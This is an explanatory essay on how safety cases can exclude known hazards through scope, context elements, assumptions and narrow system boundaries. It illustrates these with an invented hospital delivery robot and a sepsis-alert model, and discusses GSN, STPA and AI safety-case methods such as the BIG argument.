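# Excluding Known Hazards from Safety Cases Through Scope, Boundaries and Assumptions

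## What a safety case claims and where its limits are stated

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, military aircraft and medical devices, often because a regulator requires one. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough factory in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Researchers have since applied the method to artificial intelligence. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) notes that an AI system's behaviour varies with its prompts and that its risks change with further training or a new setting.

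A safety case has to specify the system it covers, what people will use the system for and where, and what is assumed. Without this information, nobody could judge the claim. But the people writing the case can also use these statements to exclude a hazard they know about and have done nothing to reduce. For example, if a robot skids on wet floors, they can claim only that it is safe on dry ones.

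### Who writes it and who reads it

In the British nuclear industry, the safety case belongs to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out what it expects in *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors that it reissued in June 2026. A site licence obliges the dutyholder to produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR wants the operators and maintenance crews who will work from the case, and the managers who will base decisions on it, to help write it. Inspectors review the result, but ONR regards the dutyholder as the case's main user.

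Defence is similar. Contractors and the project team at the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) assemble the safety case material together. If a project needs outside approval, they submit the material to a safety regulator, a certification authority, or the team that will build the equipment into a larger system. MOD's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) distinguishes the case, which is the whole argument and its evidence, from the report that summarises it.

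Stating a limit on use in a safety case does little good if the intended readers never see the document, as sometimes happens. ONR reproduces findings from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, in which fourteen service personnel died. Operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

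### Claims, arguments, evidence and the hazard log

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. One of ONR's examples is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products "in normal operation and anticipated faults". The argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to the evidence, and the evidence is facts such as engineering calculations, test results, operating experience and data on how people perform. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, which rest on evidence. The words "anticipated faults" limit ONR's fuel claim, because they exclude any fault that nobody anticipated.

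A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. Engineers record each hazard they identify in a hazard log, along with its treatment and status. MOD's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) also calls for entries to cover the sequence of events that would turn the hazard into an accident, the severity of that accident, and any decision to take no action, with the reason. The log should include accidents that could conceivably happen as well as those that already have.

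MOD tells its projects never to delete a hazard from the hazard log. They close the entry, mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", and record the justification. If the hazard belongs to a different project, they pass the information on and record that they did so. The log can therefore still list hazards that the safety argument has dropped, so it is the natural place to look for them.

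### Why every safety claim has conditions

"This machine is safe" is too incomplete to test because it does not specify who the machine is safe for, what it is doing or where. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a standard for writing safety arguments maintained by a working group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), states that no claim has "universal validity" and that authors can assert a claim only in a specified context. Its running example is a fictional industrial press. The top claim, that the press is acceptably safe to operate within one named plant, is accompanied by references to the press design, its operation and the plant.

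Other definitions include the same condition. MOD's definition of a safety case ends with "safe for a given application in a given environment", and the definition in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022), published by NASA, contains the phrase "a defined operating environment".

The scope of a safety case is the range of systems, conditions, uses, harms and time for which it claims to hold. ONR expects authors to define this scope, including the facilities the case covers, its boundaries, and any limits on how long or under what constraints it stays valid. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not support with evidence. MOD's *Typical Content of a Safety Case Report* (2007), a now-retired template, gave as ordinary examples the number of staff, their training, the pattern of use and the years in service.

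Some limit is unavoidable because evidence always comes from particular conditions. A braking test on dry vinyl is evidence about dry vinyl, and removing the word "dry" would make the safety case worse because the test results cannot support the broader claim. A stated limit is also something the operator can act on, provided that it reaches the right people. When a defence project goes ahead with limitations on use, MOD asks how those who need to know will hear of them and how anyone will enforce them.

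### Two notations and where they put the limits

Authors can write a safety case in ordinary prose, and ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on any particular notation. Two graphical notations are common.

Researchers at the University of York originated the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. A GSN diagram is a kind of tree. At the top stands a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim, and beneath it stand the smaller goals that support it. A strategy explains the step from one level to the next. Each branch ends in a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. GSN then has three further elements, which authors hang on the side of a goal or strategy:

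- A context element defines a term or restricts the range over which the claim applies.
- An assumption element holds what SCSC calls an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement".
- A justification element gives the reason for a claim or for a way of arguing, without changing what the claim means.

Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the point where the author attaches them, so a single restriction beside the top goal applies to the whole tree without being repeated. A justification applies only to its own element. In practice authors mix these up, and SCSC warns against putting an assumption such as "System has no common mode failures" in a context box. SCSC also says that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

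Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard, has only those three elements and no separate one for scope. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* puts the limit in the wording of the claim or in explanatory text attached to it, as in the example "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a stricter method built on CAE, which allows some claims to be marked as assumptions. In this method, a branch is complete when it ends in evidence, an assumption, a residual risk (one that remains after all measures) or another completed case, so a complete branch can still rest on something that nobody has shown to be true.

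### A delivery robot on dry floors

Suppose a manufacturer sells a wheeled robot that carries linen, meals and medicines around a hospital. A small GSN argument for it might run as follows.

| Element | What the authors write |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The robot is acceptably safe to deliver supplies on dry indoor floors. |
| Context | "The robot" means the model and software version in the design file. |
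| Context | "Dry indoor floors" means floors inside the hospital with no liquid on them. |
| Assumption | Hospital staff keep the delivery routes dry. |
| Strategy | Argue over each hazard in the log that falls within scope. |
| Justification | The log comes from a structured study with ward staff. |
| Supporting goal | The risk of hitting a person is acceptably low. |
| Supporting goal | The risk of shedding the load onto a person is acceptably low. |
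| Solutions | Braking tests on dry vinyl; stability tests with a full load. |

The context about dry floors sets where the claim applies, without any commitment about how often the floors are actually dry. The assumption about staff, by contrast, is an assertion that the routes are dry, made without evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the word "dry" matters. A robot that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the friction between tyre and floor, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose a robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and starts to brake 40 centimetres from a person. On a dry floor with *μ* at 0.6, it stops in about 19 centimetres. On a wet floor with *μ* at 0.2, it needs about 57 centimetres, so it hits the person at roughly 0.8 metres per second.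 This collision happens even though the braking tests are sound and the top goal may well be true.

### Unidentified, reduced and excluded hazards

A hazard can be missing from an argument because nobody thought of it. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps then shows that some patients have allergic reactions to the materials, a hazard missing from the log. The robot's makers might overlook the bacteria that its wheels carry from an isolation ward to the next corridor. The remedy is to search for hazards more thoroughly and to gather reports from people who use the system.

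The robot's makers identified collision on a dry floor as a hazard and fitted a scanner and brakes to reduce the risk. They tested both and put the results in the argument, where a reviewer can dispute them.

The makers, by contrast, knew about the skid on a wet floor. They could have capped the speed at 1.2 metres per second, which on the same numbers would bring the wet stopping distance down to 37 centimetres, within the available 40. Instead, they wrote "dry" in the claim and closed the log entry as out of scope. This is an exclusion, which removes a known hazard from the argument by scope, boundary or assumption without reducing it. Better hazard identification cannot settle whether the makers were entitled to leave it out.

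Whether a restriction reduces a hazard or only excludes it from the safety case depends on what happens in operation. If the robot has a moisture sensor and stops at the edge of a puddle, "dry floors only" describes a working control, and the safety case can include evidence for it. If the restriction exists only in the safety case, nothing stops the robot from driving into the puddle. The top claim in Hawkins's pump example covers "routine use", meaning use according to the user's guide. Hawkins points out that hospital staff may use the pump in some other way, so he requires a separate argument, with evidence from operation, that people follow the guide.

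Exclusions come in several kinds, and the robot can supply an example of each:

- By drawing a boundary, the authors assure the robot and treat the lifts, automatic doors and wireless network it depends on as part of the environment.
- By restricting operating conditions, they confine the claim to dry indoor floors.
- By naming an intended purpose, they cover the delivery of supplies and leave out the porter who rides on the back.
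- By relying on human response, they count on a nurse to press the stop button in time, and ONR lists claims of this sort, when poorly substantiated, among the symptoms of a deficient case.
- By appeal to rarity, they drop the simultaneous failure of both brakes because they judge it too infrequent to analyse.
- By setting attack aside, they leave out the intruder who takes over the steering, often on the ground that security has a case of its own.
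- By delegation, they hand a hazard to the hospital or to a supplier, and Adelard notes that a GSN assumption can mark a matter "addressed by another party".

These limits overlap, and the same hazard can be excluded in more than one way. The robot's safety case excludes the wet floor as an operating condition, the assumption about staff makes the hazard depend on human behaviour as well, and a clause in the sales contract could make the hospital responsible for it.

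## How an exclusion weakens the claim without showing it

The braking tests on the hospital robot support a conditional claim, that the robot is acceptably safe if the floor is dry. A hospital manager who is thinking of buying it wants to know how safe it will be in corridors that cleaners mop twice a day. The tests are not enough to establish this, because it also depends on how often the robot will meet a wet floor and how often it injures someone when it does. This gap is easy to overlook because someone summarising the claim "acceptably safe to deliver supplies on dry indoor floors" for a purchasing committee may well shorten it to "acceptably safe".

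### The missing half of the sum

Let A stand for the condition that the claim depends on, which here is a dry floor. The total probability of harm is then

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

where P(harm | A) is the probability of harm when A holds, and P(A) is the probability that A holds. Braking tests on dry vinyl are evidence about P(harm | A). The exclusion drops the whole second product from the argument, however large it is.

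To see how large it can be, suppose the robot causes 1 injury per million kilometres on dry floors and 100 per million on wet ones, and travels 0.5% of its distance on wet floors. The formula also works for injury rates, with shares of distance in place of P(A) and P(not A).

| Floor | Share of distance | Injuries per million km on that floor | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99.5% | 1 | 0.995 |
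| Wet | 0.5% | 100 | 0.500 |
| All floors | 100% | | 1.495 |

The overall rate is 1.495 injuries per million kilometres, and a third of those injuries happen in conditions the claim excludes. The makers can truthfully report a rate of 1 on dry floors, even though the hospital's overall rate is almost 50% higher.

Making the product safer on dry floors increases the share of injuries that the claim excludes. If the makers cut the dry-floor rate from 1 to 0.1, the figure they report improves tenfold, but the total falls only to about 0.6, and wet floors then account for five in every six injuries. The share also depends on the buyer. At the original dry-floor rate, a hospital where 2% of the distance travelled is on wet floors has a total of 2.98, two-thirds of it from wet floors, although the manufacturer's safety case is the same.

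We know the injury rate on wet floors in this example because we invented it. Real makers who exclude a condition often have no reason to measure what happens in it, and then P(harm | not A) could be anything up to 1. A cautious reader would assume it is 1 and could rely only on A rarely failing. To show fewer than one injury per million trips, she would have to show that the robot meets a wet floor on fewer than one trip in a million, which is unrealistic in a building where floors are mopped.

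The makers' assumption that staff keep the routes dry amounts to setting P(A) to 1, which makes the second product zero. On the invented numbers, this is wrong for one kilometre in every 200, and a reviewer could discover the error by walking the corridors. The makers' context element about dry floors leaves P(A) unspecified, so a reviewer who found a wet floor on the same walk would have nothing to object to.

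### Searching for fallacies in three real cases

The robot's argument has no logical errors, so a reviewer who checks only the reasoning could approve it. Real safety cases do contain such errors, and some of these have the same effect as an exclusion.

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument independently, marked reasoning they thought was faulty, and agreed on a joint list.

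| Safety case | Part examined | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A single safety case for all European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

These counts are rough. In the first case the reviewers agreed on only four findings, and about half of the 29 came from one faulty inference repeated in the argument. Both airspace documents were preliminary. The study covered only the form of the arguments, so the counts don't measure how safe the systems were.

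Both reviewers thought the Opalinus Clay case was the strongest of the three. It argues that the clay is stable enough for the store to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. A panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse, and the document describes how. Greenwell and colleagues objected that a critic could suspect the panel of rejecting scenarios that deserved analysis. They wanted the case to name some of the rejected scenarios and give the panel's reasons. Without the names, a reader cannot write down what "not A" is or estimate its contribution.

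The same document states another limit openly. It assumes that anyone who disturbs the store in future will have present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues found it hard to imagine how anyone could avoid this assumption, though they pointed out that unforeseen inventions might make the analysis moot. That is a lot to assume over ten million years, but because the assumption is written down, readers can decide how far to trust the result.

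The whole-airspace case has a different kind of gap. One version of its argument goes area by area, and neither version considers what happens between areas, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to one in the next region. Both reviewers marked this as fallacious composition, which means inferring that a whole has some property because its parts do, without considering how the parts interact. Every region could follow its own rules and an aircraft could still be at risk while crossing a border. A reader cannot tell from the argument alone whether the authors left handoffs to another document or forgot about them.

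Greenwell and colleagues combined their findings with five existing lists of fallacies to make a taxonomy of 33 fallacies in eight groups. One group, circular reasoning, includes defining a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true. The robot's makers would do this if they defined a "suitable floor" as one on which the robot can stop in time.

Another entry, ignoring available counter-evidence, shows why a fallacy check can miss an exclusion. A failed braking test on wet vinyl refutes the claim "the robot is safe", and an author who left it out would be committing this fallacy. The test does not refute "the robot is safe on dry floors", so an author who adds "on dry floors" to the claim can omit the test without any logical fault.

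The taxonomy doesn't help determine whether anyone would add the words for that reason, because it assumes that safety arguments contain no wilful attempts at deception and excludes the fallacies that depend on them. This is sensible in a checklist for honest engineers, but it means the checklist doesn't cover cases where someone narrows a claim to bury a bad result.

Greenwell and colleagues also removed the "scope fallacy", a term from logic. *Scope Fallacy*, an entry in the Fallacy Files, one of the five lists they used, explains that the term concerns how much of a sentence a word such as "not" governs. For example, "All that glitters is not gold" could mean that nothing glittering is gold or that some glittering things are not. Removing this fallacy therefore has no bearing on whether limits to a system's scope are a common problem.

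### What a context element commits its author to

Whether a reviewer asks how often the floors are wet depends partly on what she thinks a GSN context element does, and specialists have not agreed on this. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, took an example from the first version of the GSN standard. The top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and beside it hangs a context element that reads "Control System Definition". He found three ways to interpret it:

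- The author is asserting that the system in operation matches the definition. This is a premise, and if it is false the argument fails.
- The author is identifying which system the argument is about. This is a clarification, which cannot be true or false.
- The author is pointing to a document where the reader can find details. The effect on the argument is unclear, because a reader might take anything from the document.

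The standard prohibited authors from using context to support the validity of a claim, which rules out the premise. But a 2011 proposal for "assured safety arguments", which Graydon co-wrote, depends on the premise. Under that proposal, an author who attaches a list of credible hazards as context also claims that the list is complete and correct.

Graydon describes how this could let a hazard through when two people review different parts of a large argument. One sees the hazard list in a context element and reads it as explaining a term, so sees nothing to check. The other reads it as a claim that the list is complete, but assumes that somebody has already checked it. Nobody checks it, and the system goes into service with a significant hazard unaddressed.

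He gives a second example about operating conditions, which fits the robot closely. Suppose the context element about dry floors refers to a site description, which includes the statement that cleaners dry every floor within five minutes. A reviewer who reads the element as a limit on the claim has no reason to test that statement. The hospital's safety officer later reads the description and concludes that the reviewer must have accepted it.

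Graydon proposes using context only to explain terms. Each context element has the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase and Y is its meaning, and the reader judges the argument as if Y replaced X wherever it appears. Anything that could be false must go elsewhere, such as in a goal with its own evidence. When he reworked an argument for an insulin pump this way, he made the completeness of the hazard log a separate goal and changed "credible hazards" to "identified credible hazards". He also advised against using context to define terms whose ordinary meaning would mislead readers of the argument. Defining "hospital floors" as dry hospital floors would go against that advice.

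Graydon's rules deal well with hidden premises but do less about exclusions. An author may still limit the pump argument to "routine use". The reader now sees the limit clearly, but because an explanation of a term can't be false, the author doesn't have to give evidence about how often people depart from the user's guide. Graydon also acknowledged that there were very few published examples for testing whether his definition covers all the ways authors use context.

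The official rules still permit more than one reading of a context element. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), which defines GSN for software tools, allows the element to be either an "axiomatic claim", which the author takes as true without argument, or a reference to a document or other artefact. A tool can therefore store a premise or a reference under the same symbol. Writing the argument in prose does not avoid the problem, since Attwood, Conmy and Kelly (2014) warn that loosely worded text can leave readers unsure of the scope within which a claim is valid.

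A change may come through the Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that publishes software standards. Its Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a common format for storing safety cases and similar arguments. In April 2026, Robert Martin of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, asked for SACM to support Graydon's notion of context. *SACM 2.4 RTF*, OMG's list of open issues, includes the request, last updated in June 2026. The draft text in OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4* uses Graydon's form almost unchanged, "PHRASE is interpreted as EXPLICATION", with the insulin pump as its example.

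The draft has two weaknesses. It puts the new element in a chapter marked "informative", which in a standard means that nobody has to follow it. It also lets an author leave the explanation blank and refer to a document instead, which brings back the open-ended pointer that Graydon wanted to remove.

### Objections that cannot reach a narrow claim

Another way to test a safety case is to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts examples from two decades of publications into seven categories: logical fallacies, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, system structure, deliberate attack and uncertainty.

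Gohar and colleagues give scope no category of its own. They put failed assumptions under operating context, which covers cases where a system's "predefined standards or assumptions do not hold in its operating environment". The subtypes are faults, human errors, wrong configuration, failed monitoring and environmental factors. They write each defeater as an "unless" clause. For example, a small drone's battery will be adequate for the mission unless stronger wind than anticipated drains it or the pilot miscalculates the length of the flight. For this category, they advise showing that the system can detect such failures, handle them and recover.

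The "unless" form shows which statements a defeater can challenge. "Hospital staff keep the delivery routes dry, unless a patient spills a drink at night" is a good objection, but "The robot is acceptably safe on dry floors, unless the floor is wet" is not, because the claim already excludes wet floors. An author can therefore protect a safety case from a defeater by moving a condition from the assumptions into the claim. The drone argument is partly protected in the same way. Its main claim is that the drone can complete its mission safely "in the specified environmental conditions", so a crash in a gale beyond the specification would not defeat that claim.

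Two other categories are close to scope, but neither covers a hazard that the authors identified and then ruled out. Requirements defeaters include missing requirements, such as when nobody designed diagnostics to check the radio link. Uncertainty defeaters include "unknown unknowns", which may lie outside the current scope but are by definition hazards that nobody has identified.

The missing category may reflect the sources more than real reviews. Gohar and colleagues had only six safety arguments, drawn from ten papers and including their own work on drones, and they left user trials for later. They took most of their fallacies from Greenwell and colleagues, using a three-part grouping that Greenwell's team had tried and abandoned. They offer the taxonomy as a checklist but warn that fixed categories could limit what analysts think of. A team that relied on it alone could work through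 all seven categories without asking what the claim leaves out.

### Three tests for an exclusion

An exclusion leaves P(harm | not A) × P(not A) out of the argument. A reviewer can therefore ask what keeps that product small, who is responsible for it, and who adds it to the total probability of harm.

Something has to enforce the condition, either by keeping it true during operation or by stopping the system when it no longer holds. Suppose the makers fit a moisture sensor that cuts the distance the robot travels on wet floors by 90%. The wet-floor contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.05 injuries per million kilometres, and the total falls to about 1.05. An instruction in the manual to keep floors dry might also help, but only as far as staff read it and can follow it.

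*Does the hazard have an owner who can act?* An owner is a person or organisation that knows about the hazard, has accepted responsibility for it and can reduce it. The hospital's head of cleaning could qualify, since she can change the mopping hours or close a corridor to the robot. A night nurse who finds a puddle may be unable to do either. The assumption in the robot's safety case refers only to "hospital staff", so everyone can think it means somebody else.

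*Is the remaining risk counted somewhere?* Even with a good sensor and a diligent head of cleaning, the robot will sometimes drive through water. Someone needs to estimate that risk and include it in a total given to the person who decides whether to use the robot. The manufacturer's total covers only dry floors. If the hospital's assessment starts from the manufacturer's conclusion that the robot is safe, the wet-floor injuries appear in neither document. The hospital might reasonably accept a total of 1.05, or even 1.495, because the robot spares porters' backs and delivers medicines on time, but it needs the figure to make that decision.

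An exclusion can pass one of these tests and fail another. A hospital might estimate the wet-floor risk accurately but do nothing to reduce it, or fit the sensor but never estimate the risk from puddles it misses. The robot's exclusion, as written, fails all three. Nothing stops the robot at a puddle, no named person has accepted the hazard, and the hazard log entry is closed as out of scope with no estimate attached. The makers could fix this with a sensor, an agreement with the head of cleaning and an entry in the hospital's risk assessment, and still keep the word "dry" in the claim.

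## Drawing the system boundary around the technology alone

Readers can at least see from the word "dry" in the robot's top claim which floors the makers left out. A system boundary, the line between what a safety case assures and what it treats as environment, can remove a hazard without any such word in the claim. When the makers define "the robot" as the model and software version in the design file, they also exclude from the analysis the porters who load it and the managers who decide how many porters to employ.

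### How a hazard becomes environment

The makers can do this in four ordinary steps:

1. They define the item they will analyse, which is the chassis, motors, brakes, scanner and software.
2. They list the ways each part can fail. A brake can seize, the scanner can go blind and the software can hang.
3. They describe the surroundings as fixed. Trained porters load the robot up to a marked height, technicians replace the brake pads every six months, and visitors keep out of its path.
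4. They show that the listed failures pose an acceptably low risk in those surroundings, and conclude that the robot is acceptably safe.

Suppose the hospital cuts the number of porters. The remaining porters stack linen above the mark to save trips, and the load tips onto a visitor. The accident matches nothing on the list of failures, because every part of the robot worked. The makers had correctly described the porters as trained, but the porters were also short of time.

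Hospitals often change the conditions the makers assumed. A hospital short of money may replace the brake pads only once a year, and a manager who ranks porters by deliveries per shift gives them a reason to overload the robot. Staffing, training, incentives, maintenance and passers-by all affect the risk, but none of them is a part that can fail.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) fits the overloaded robot well. It attributes accidents to inadequate control across people, organisations and machines. As Dobbe (2022) explains in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, control includes the physical design, the actions of operators, company rules, regulation, and a culture in which staff report problems. A load sensor, a careful porter or a manager who employs enough porters could each help keep the robot's load below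 the mark.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method that goes with this model. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) points out that older methods look for accidents that start with the failure of a single component, while STPA also covers unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what feedback comes back. For each action in the diagram, they consider whether a hazard could arise if the action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early, the conditions listed in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). Finally, they work out why someone or something might act that way and write requirements to prevent it.

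Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". The makers applied a less strict test, since they assumed well-behaved porters and visitors. Dobbe concludes from Leveson's definition that designers should draw the system boundary to include the conditions over which they have some control. Dobbe adds that designers will rarely control everything that contributes to an accident, so someone also has to assign responsibility for the rest through institutions such as management and regulation.

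### One sepsis alert, analysed twice

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying treatment is dangerous. Suppose a company sells a machine-learning model that reads each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and blood tests from hospital records. When it calculates a high risk of sepsis, it sends an alert to a nurse's phone. The tool and its numbers are invented.

The company's analysts first draw the boundary around the model, with data as input and a score as output. They list five failures: the model misses a case, raises a false alarm, mishandles a missing value, becomes less accurate as the mix of patients changes, or stops running. On past records, the model flags 90% of the patients who had sepsis and 10% of those who did not. The analysts judge this good enough and claim the model is acceptably safe.

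They then move the boundary out to the ward and use STPA. The losses are harm from late treatment and from needless treatment. In the control structure, the model alerts a nurse, the nurse calls a doctor and the doctor orders antibiotics, while a ward manager sets staffing and training. This analysis adds the following hazards.

| What goes wrong | Why it happens on the ward | Who could reduce it |
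|---|---|---|
| The alert comes too late | Nurses on a busy shift enter readings two hours after taking them | The maker and the ward manager |
| A nurse ignores a correct alert | Most of the earlier alerts were false | The maker |
| A nurse stops checking a patient too soon | She thinks a low score means the patient is well | The maker and whoever trains the nurses |
| Nobody receives the alert | A temporary nurse has no login for the phone | The ward manager |
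| A different patient falls unseen | The only nurse nearby has gone to answer a false alert | The ward manager |
| A doctor prescribes needless antibiotics | Managers rank doctors by how many alerts they treat | Hospital managers |
| Scores become wrong overnight | The laboratory changes its units and does not tell the maker | The laboratory and the maker |

An analyst who drew the boundary around the model alone might still write "input data out of date" in the hazard log. But she would have no reason to watch a night shift, so she wouldn't know how often the data goes out of date or why.

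Widening the boundary to include the nurses and doctors who respond to alerts also changes the estimated benefit. Suppose 20 patients in every 1,000 develop sepsis. The model flags 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980, so more than five alerts in six are false. If nurses act promptly on two-thirds of the correct alerts, they call a doctor for 12 patients. If the doctor arrives in time for three-quarters of those, nine patients get timely treatment because of the tool. A hospital manager who read that the model "detects 90% of cases" could easily expect 18 patients to benefit in this way.

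If staff responded as before, raising the detection rate to 95% would help only one more patient in every 2,000. Getting nurses to act on five out of six correct alerts would help more than four additional patients in every 2,000. If the company reaches 95% by lowering the alert threshold, nurses will also see more false alarms and may ignore more correct alerts.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes an STPA that puts clinicians, the software's interface and the clinical workflow inside the system boundary. It considers causes of harm such as incomplete feedback, misleading explanations and clinicians who trust the output too readily. A test of accuracy on past cases would miss all of these. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) sorts sociotechnical problems into eleven kinds,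 drawing on fieldwork, workshops with practitioners and long-term studies of tools in use.

Some of the harm may fall on staff. According to a white paper publicised by the University of York, which builds on a study of six AI decision-support tools, clinicians could become "liability sinks" who bear all the legal responsibility for a decision that a flawed tool had influenced. A company would not find this hazard by studying its model, because the model performs the same whoever is liable.

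### The framing trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues made an early version of this argument for AI in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They coined "framing trap" for a failure to model the entire system over which people want to enforce a social criterion such as fairness. Researchers were checking a model's inputs and outputs for bias but leaving out the people who act on the outputs.

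Their main example is a score that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The makers might guarantee that, if a court uses certain thresholds, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But the score is only a recommendation to a judge, and judges do not follow such recommendations consistently. In a hypothetical case, the tool recommends release for 60% of both Black and white defendants. The judge follows every release recommendation for white defendants, overrides one in four for Black defendants, and releases nobody else. She therefore releases 60% of white defendants and 45% of Black defendants, a 15-point disparity that was not in the tool's recommendations.

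Selbst and colleagues argued from examples and did not measure how often such guarantees fail. Part of their paper depends on fairness being a disputed concept, which is less of a problem when the harm is a collision or a late diagnosis. But the example of the judge doesn't depend on that dispute, and it applies equally to a nurse who receives a sepsis alert.

Dobbe extended the argument to safety. One of his cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families went into heavy debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. The Dutch data protection agency concluded that officials had used a risk classification system. If the system boundary includes only the classifier, each wrongly flagged family is a false positive, and the loss of its home is outside the analysis.

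Dobbe examined the case with a process model in which safe control requires a goal that includes the safety constraints, the means to act, a way to observe the state of what is being controlled, and a model of how it behaves. The Dutch system could influence decisions about families, but Dobbe found that it relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not account for the effects of a false accusation on a household. He argued that including the families' health and finances in the analysis would have led to constraints against unjustified accusations, such as proper legal protection.

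That may be right, but Dobbe already knew what had happened when he decided what the analysis should have included, and investigations were still under way. The case shows that a wider boundary can include such a hazard, but not that officials using STPA would have thought of it in time.

Official descriptions of system safety already include people and organisations. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, quotes the Report's definition, which covers "organisational structures, and human factors". The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people working on AI safety act on this definition.

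### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, published in March 2025 by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, sets out a way to build the wider boundary into a safety case. It presents a "whole-system approach" for AI of varying capability, autonomy and criticality. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument covers safety alongside other ethical issues, brings the social, ethical and technical aspects together, and builds on established practice in safety-critical industries.

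The BIG argument combines three existing methods, listed on the University of York's page *The BIG Argument*: AMLAS for assuring machine-learning components, SACE for autonomous systems in complex environments, and PRAISE for ethics. In a BIG argument for the sepsis alert, the 90% detection rate would support one branch, about the model. The argument would need other branches for the late readings, the ignored alerts and the doctors' incentives.

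No published trial of the complete argument seems to exist yet. In June 2026, York's page offered the paper, a brochure and the component methods. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), a paper on self-driving software, lists BIG among recent methods for assuring machine learning. This suggests that other researchers have noticed BIG, but it isn't evidence that BIG works.

*Ethics in conversation* provides some evidence about the ethics component. It describes applying an ethics argument of this kind to Dora, an AI telemedicine system, which identified risks to frontline clinicians, particularly to their autonomy, as a priority for evaluation. This is encouraging, because an analysis of the software alone could easily leave out its effect on the clinician's job. But these are interim findings from one system, and they cannot show whether a full BIG argument finds enough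 extra hazards to justify the work.

### Why developers keep the boundary narrow

Analysing a whole workplace takes a lot of effort. *Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes an STPA by four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists (specialists who plan radiation doses). They began before their clinic had treated anyone on the new system and continued through the first year of treatments. The analysis covered one system in one clinic, and a company with 200 hospital customers could hardly repeat it for each of them.

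Supporters of STPA take seriously the resources it requires. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method try it first in a narrow context, to learn what resources it takes and what benefits it brings. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the process in a few weeks, and analysts can often reuse parts of an earlier analysis. Selbst and colleagues also concede that including every person and thing that interacts with a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues add in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) that abstraction is a general principle of sociotechnical systems too, so an analyst who widens the boundary must still decide what to leave out.

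A narrow boundary also makes responsibility clearer. The engineers who built the sepsis model understand it, and a regulator can hold them to account for their test results. If their safety case also discussed night staffing, hospital managers might assume that the company had dealt with it. The company cannot hire nurses or stop managers from ranking doctors, and it could never support a promise that every customer's ward will have enough staff.

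These are good reasons to leave staffing outside the boundary, but they don't justify drawing it around the model alone. The company cannot make nurses enter readings on time, but it can display the age of each reading and withhold a score when the data is too old. It can also send an unanswered alert to a second nurse. Dobbe's criterion requires only some control, so late readings and unanswered alerts belong in the company's analysis. As a similar compromise, Selbst and colleagues suggest including at least one technical and one social element. For the sepsis alert, these could be the model and the nurse who receives its alerts.

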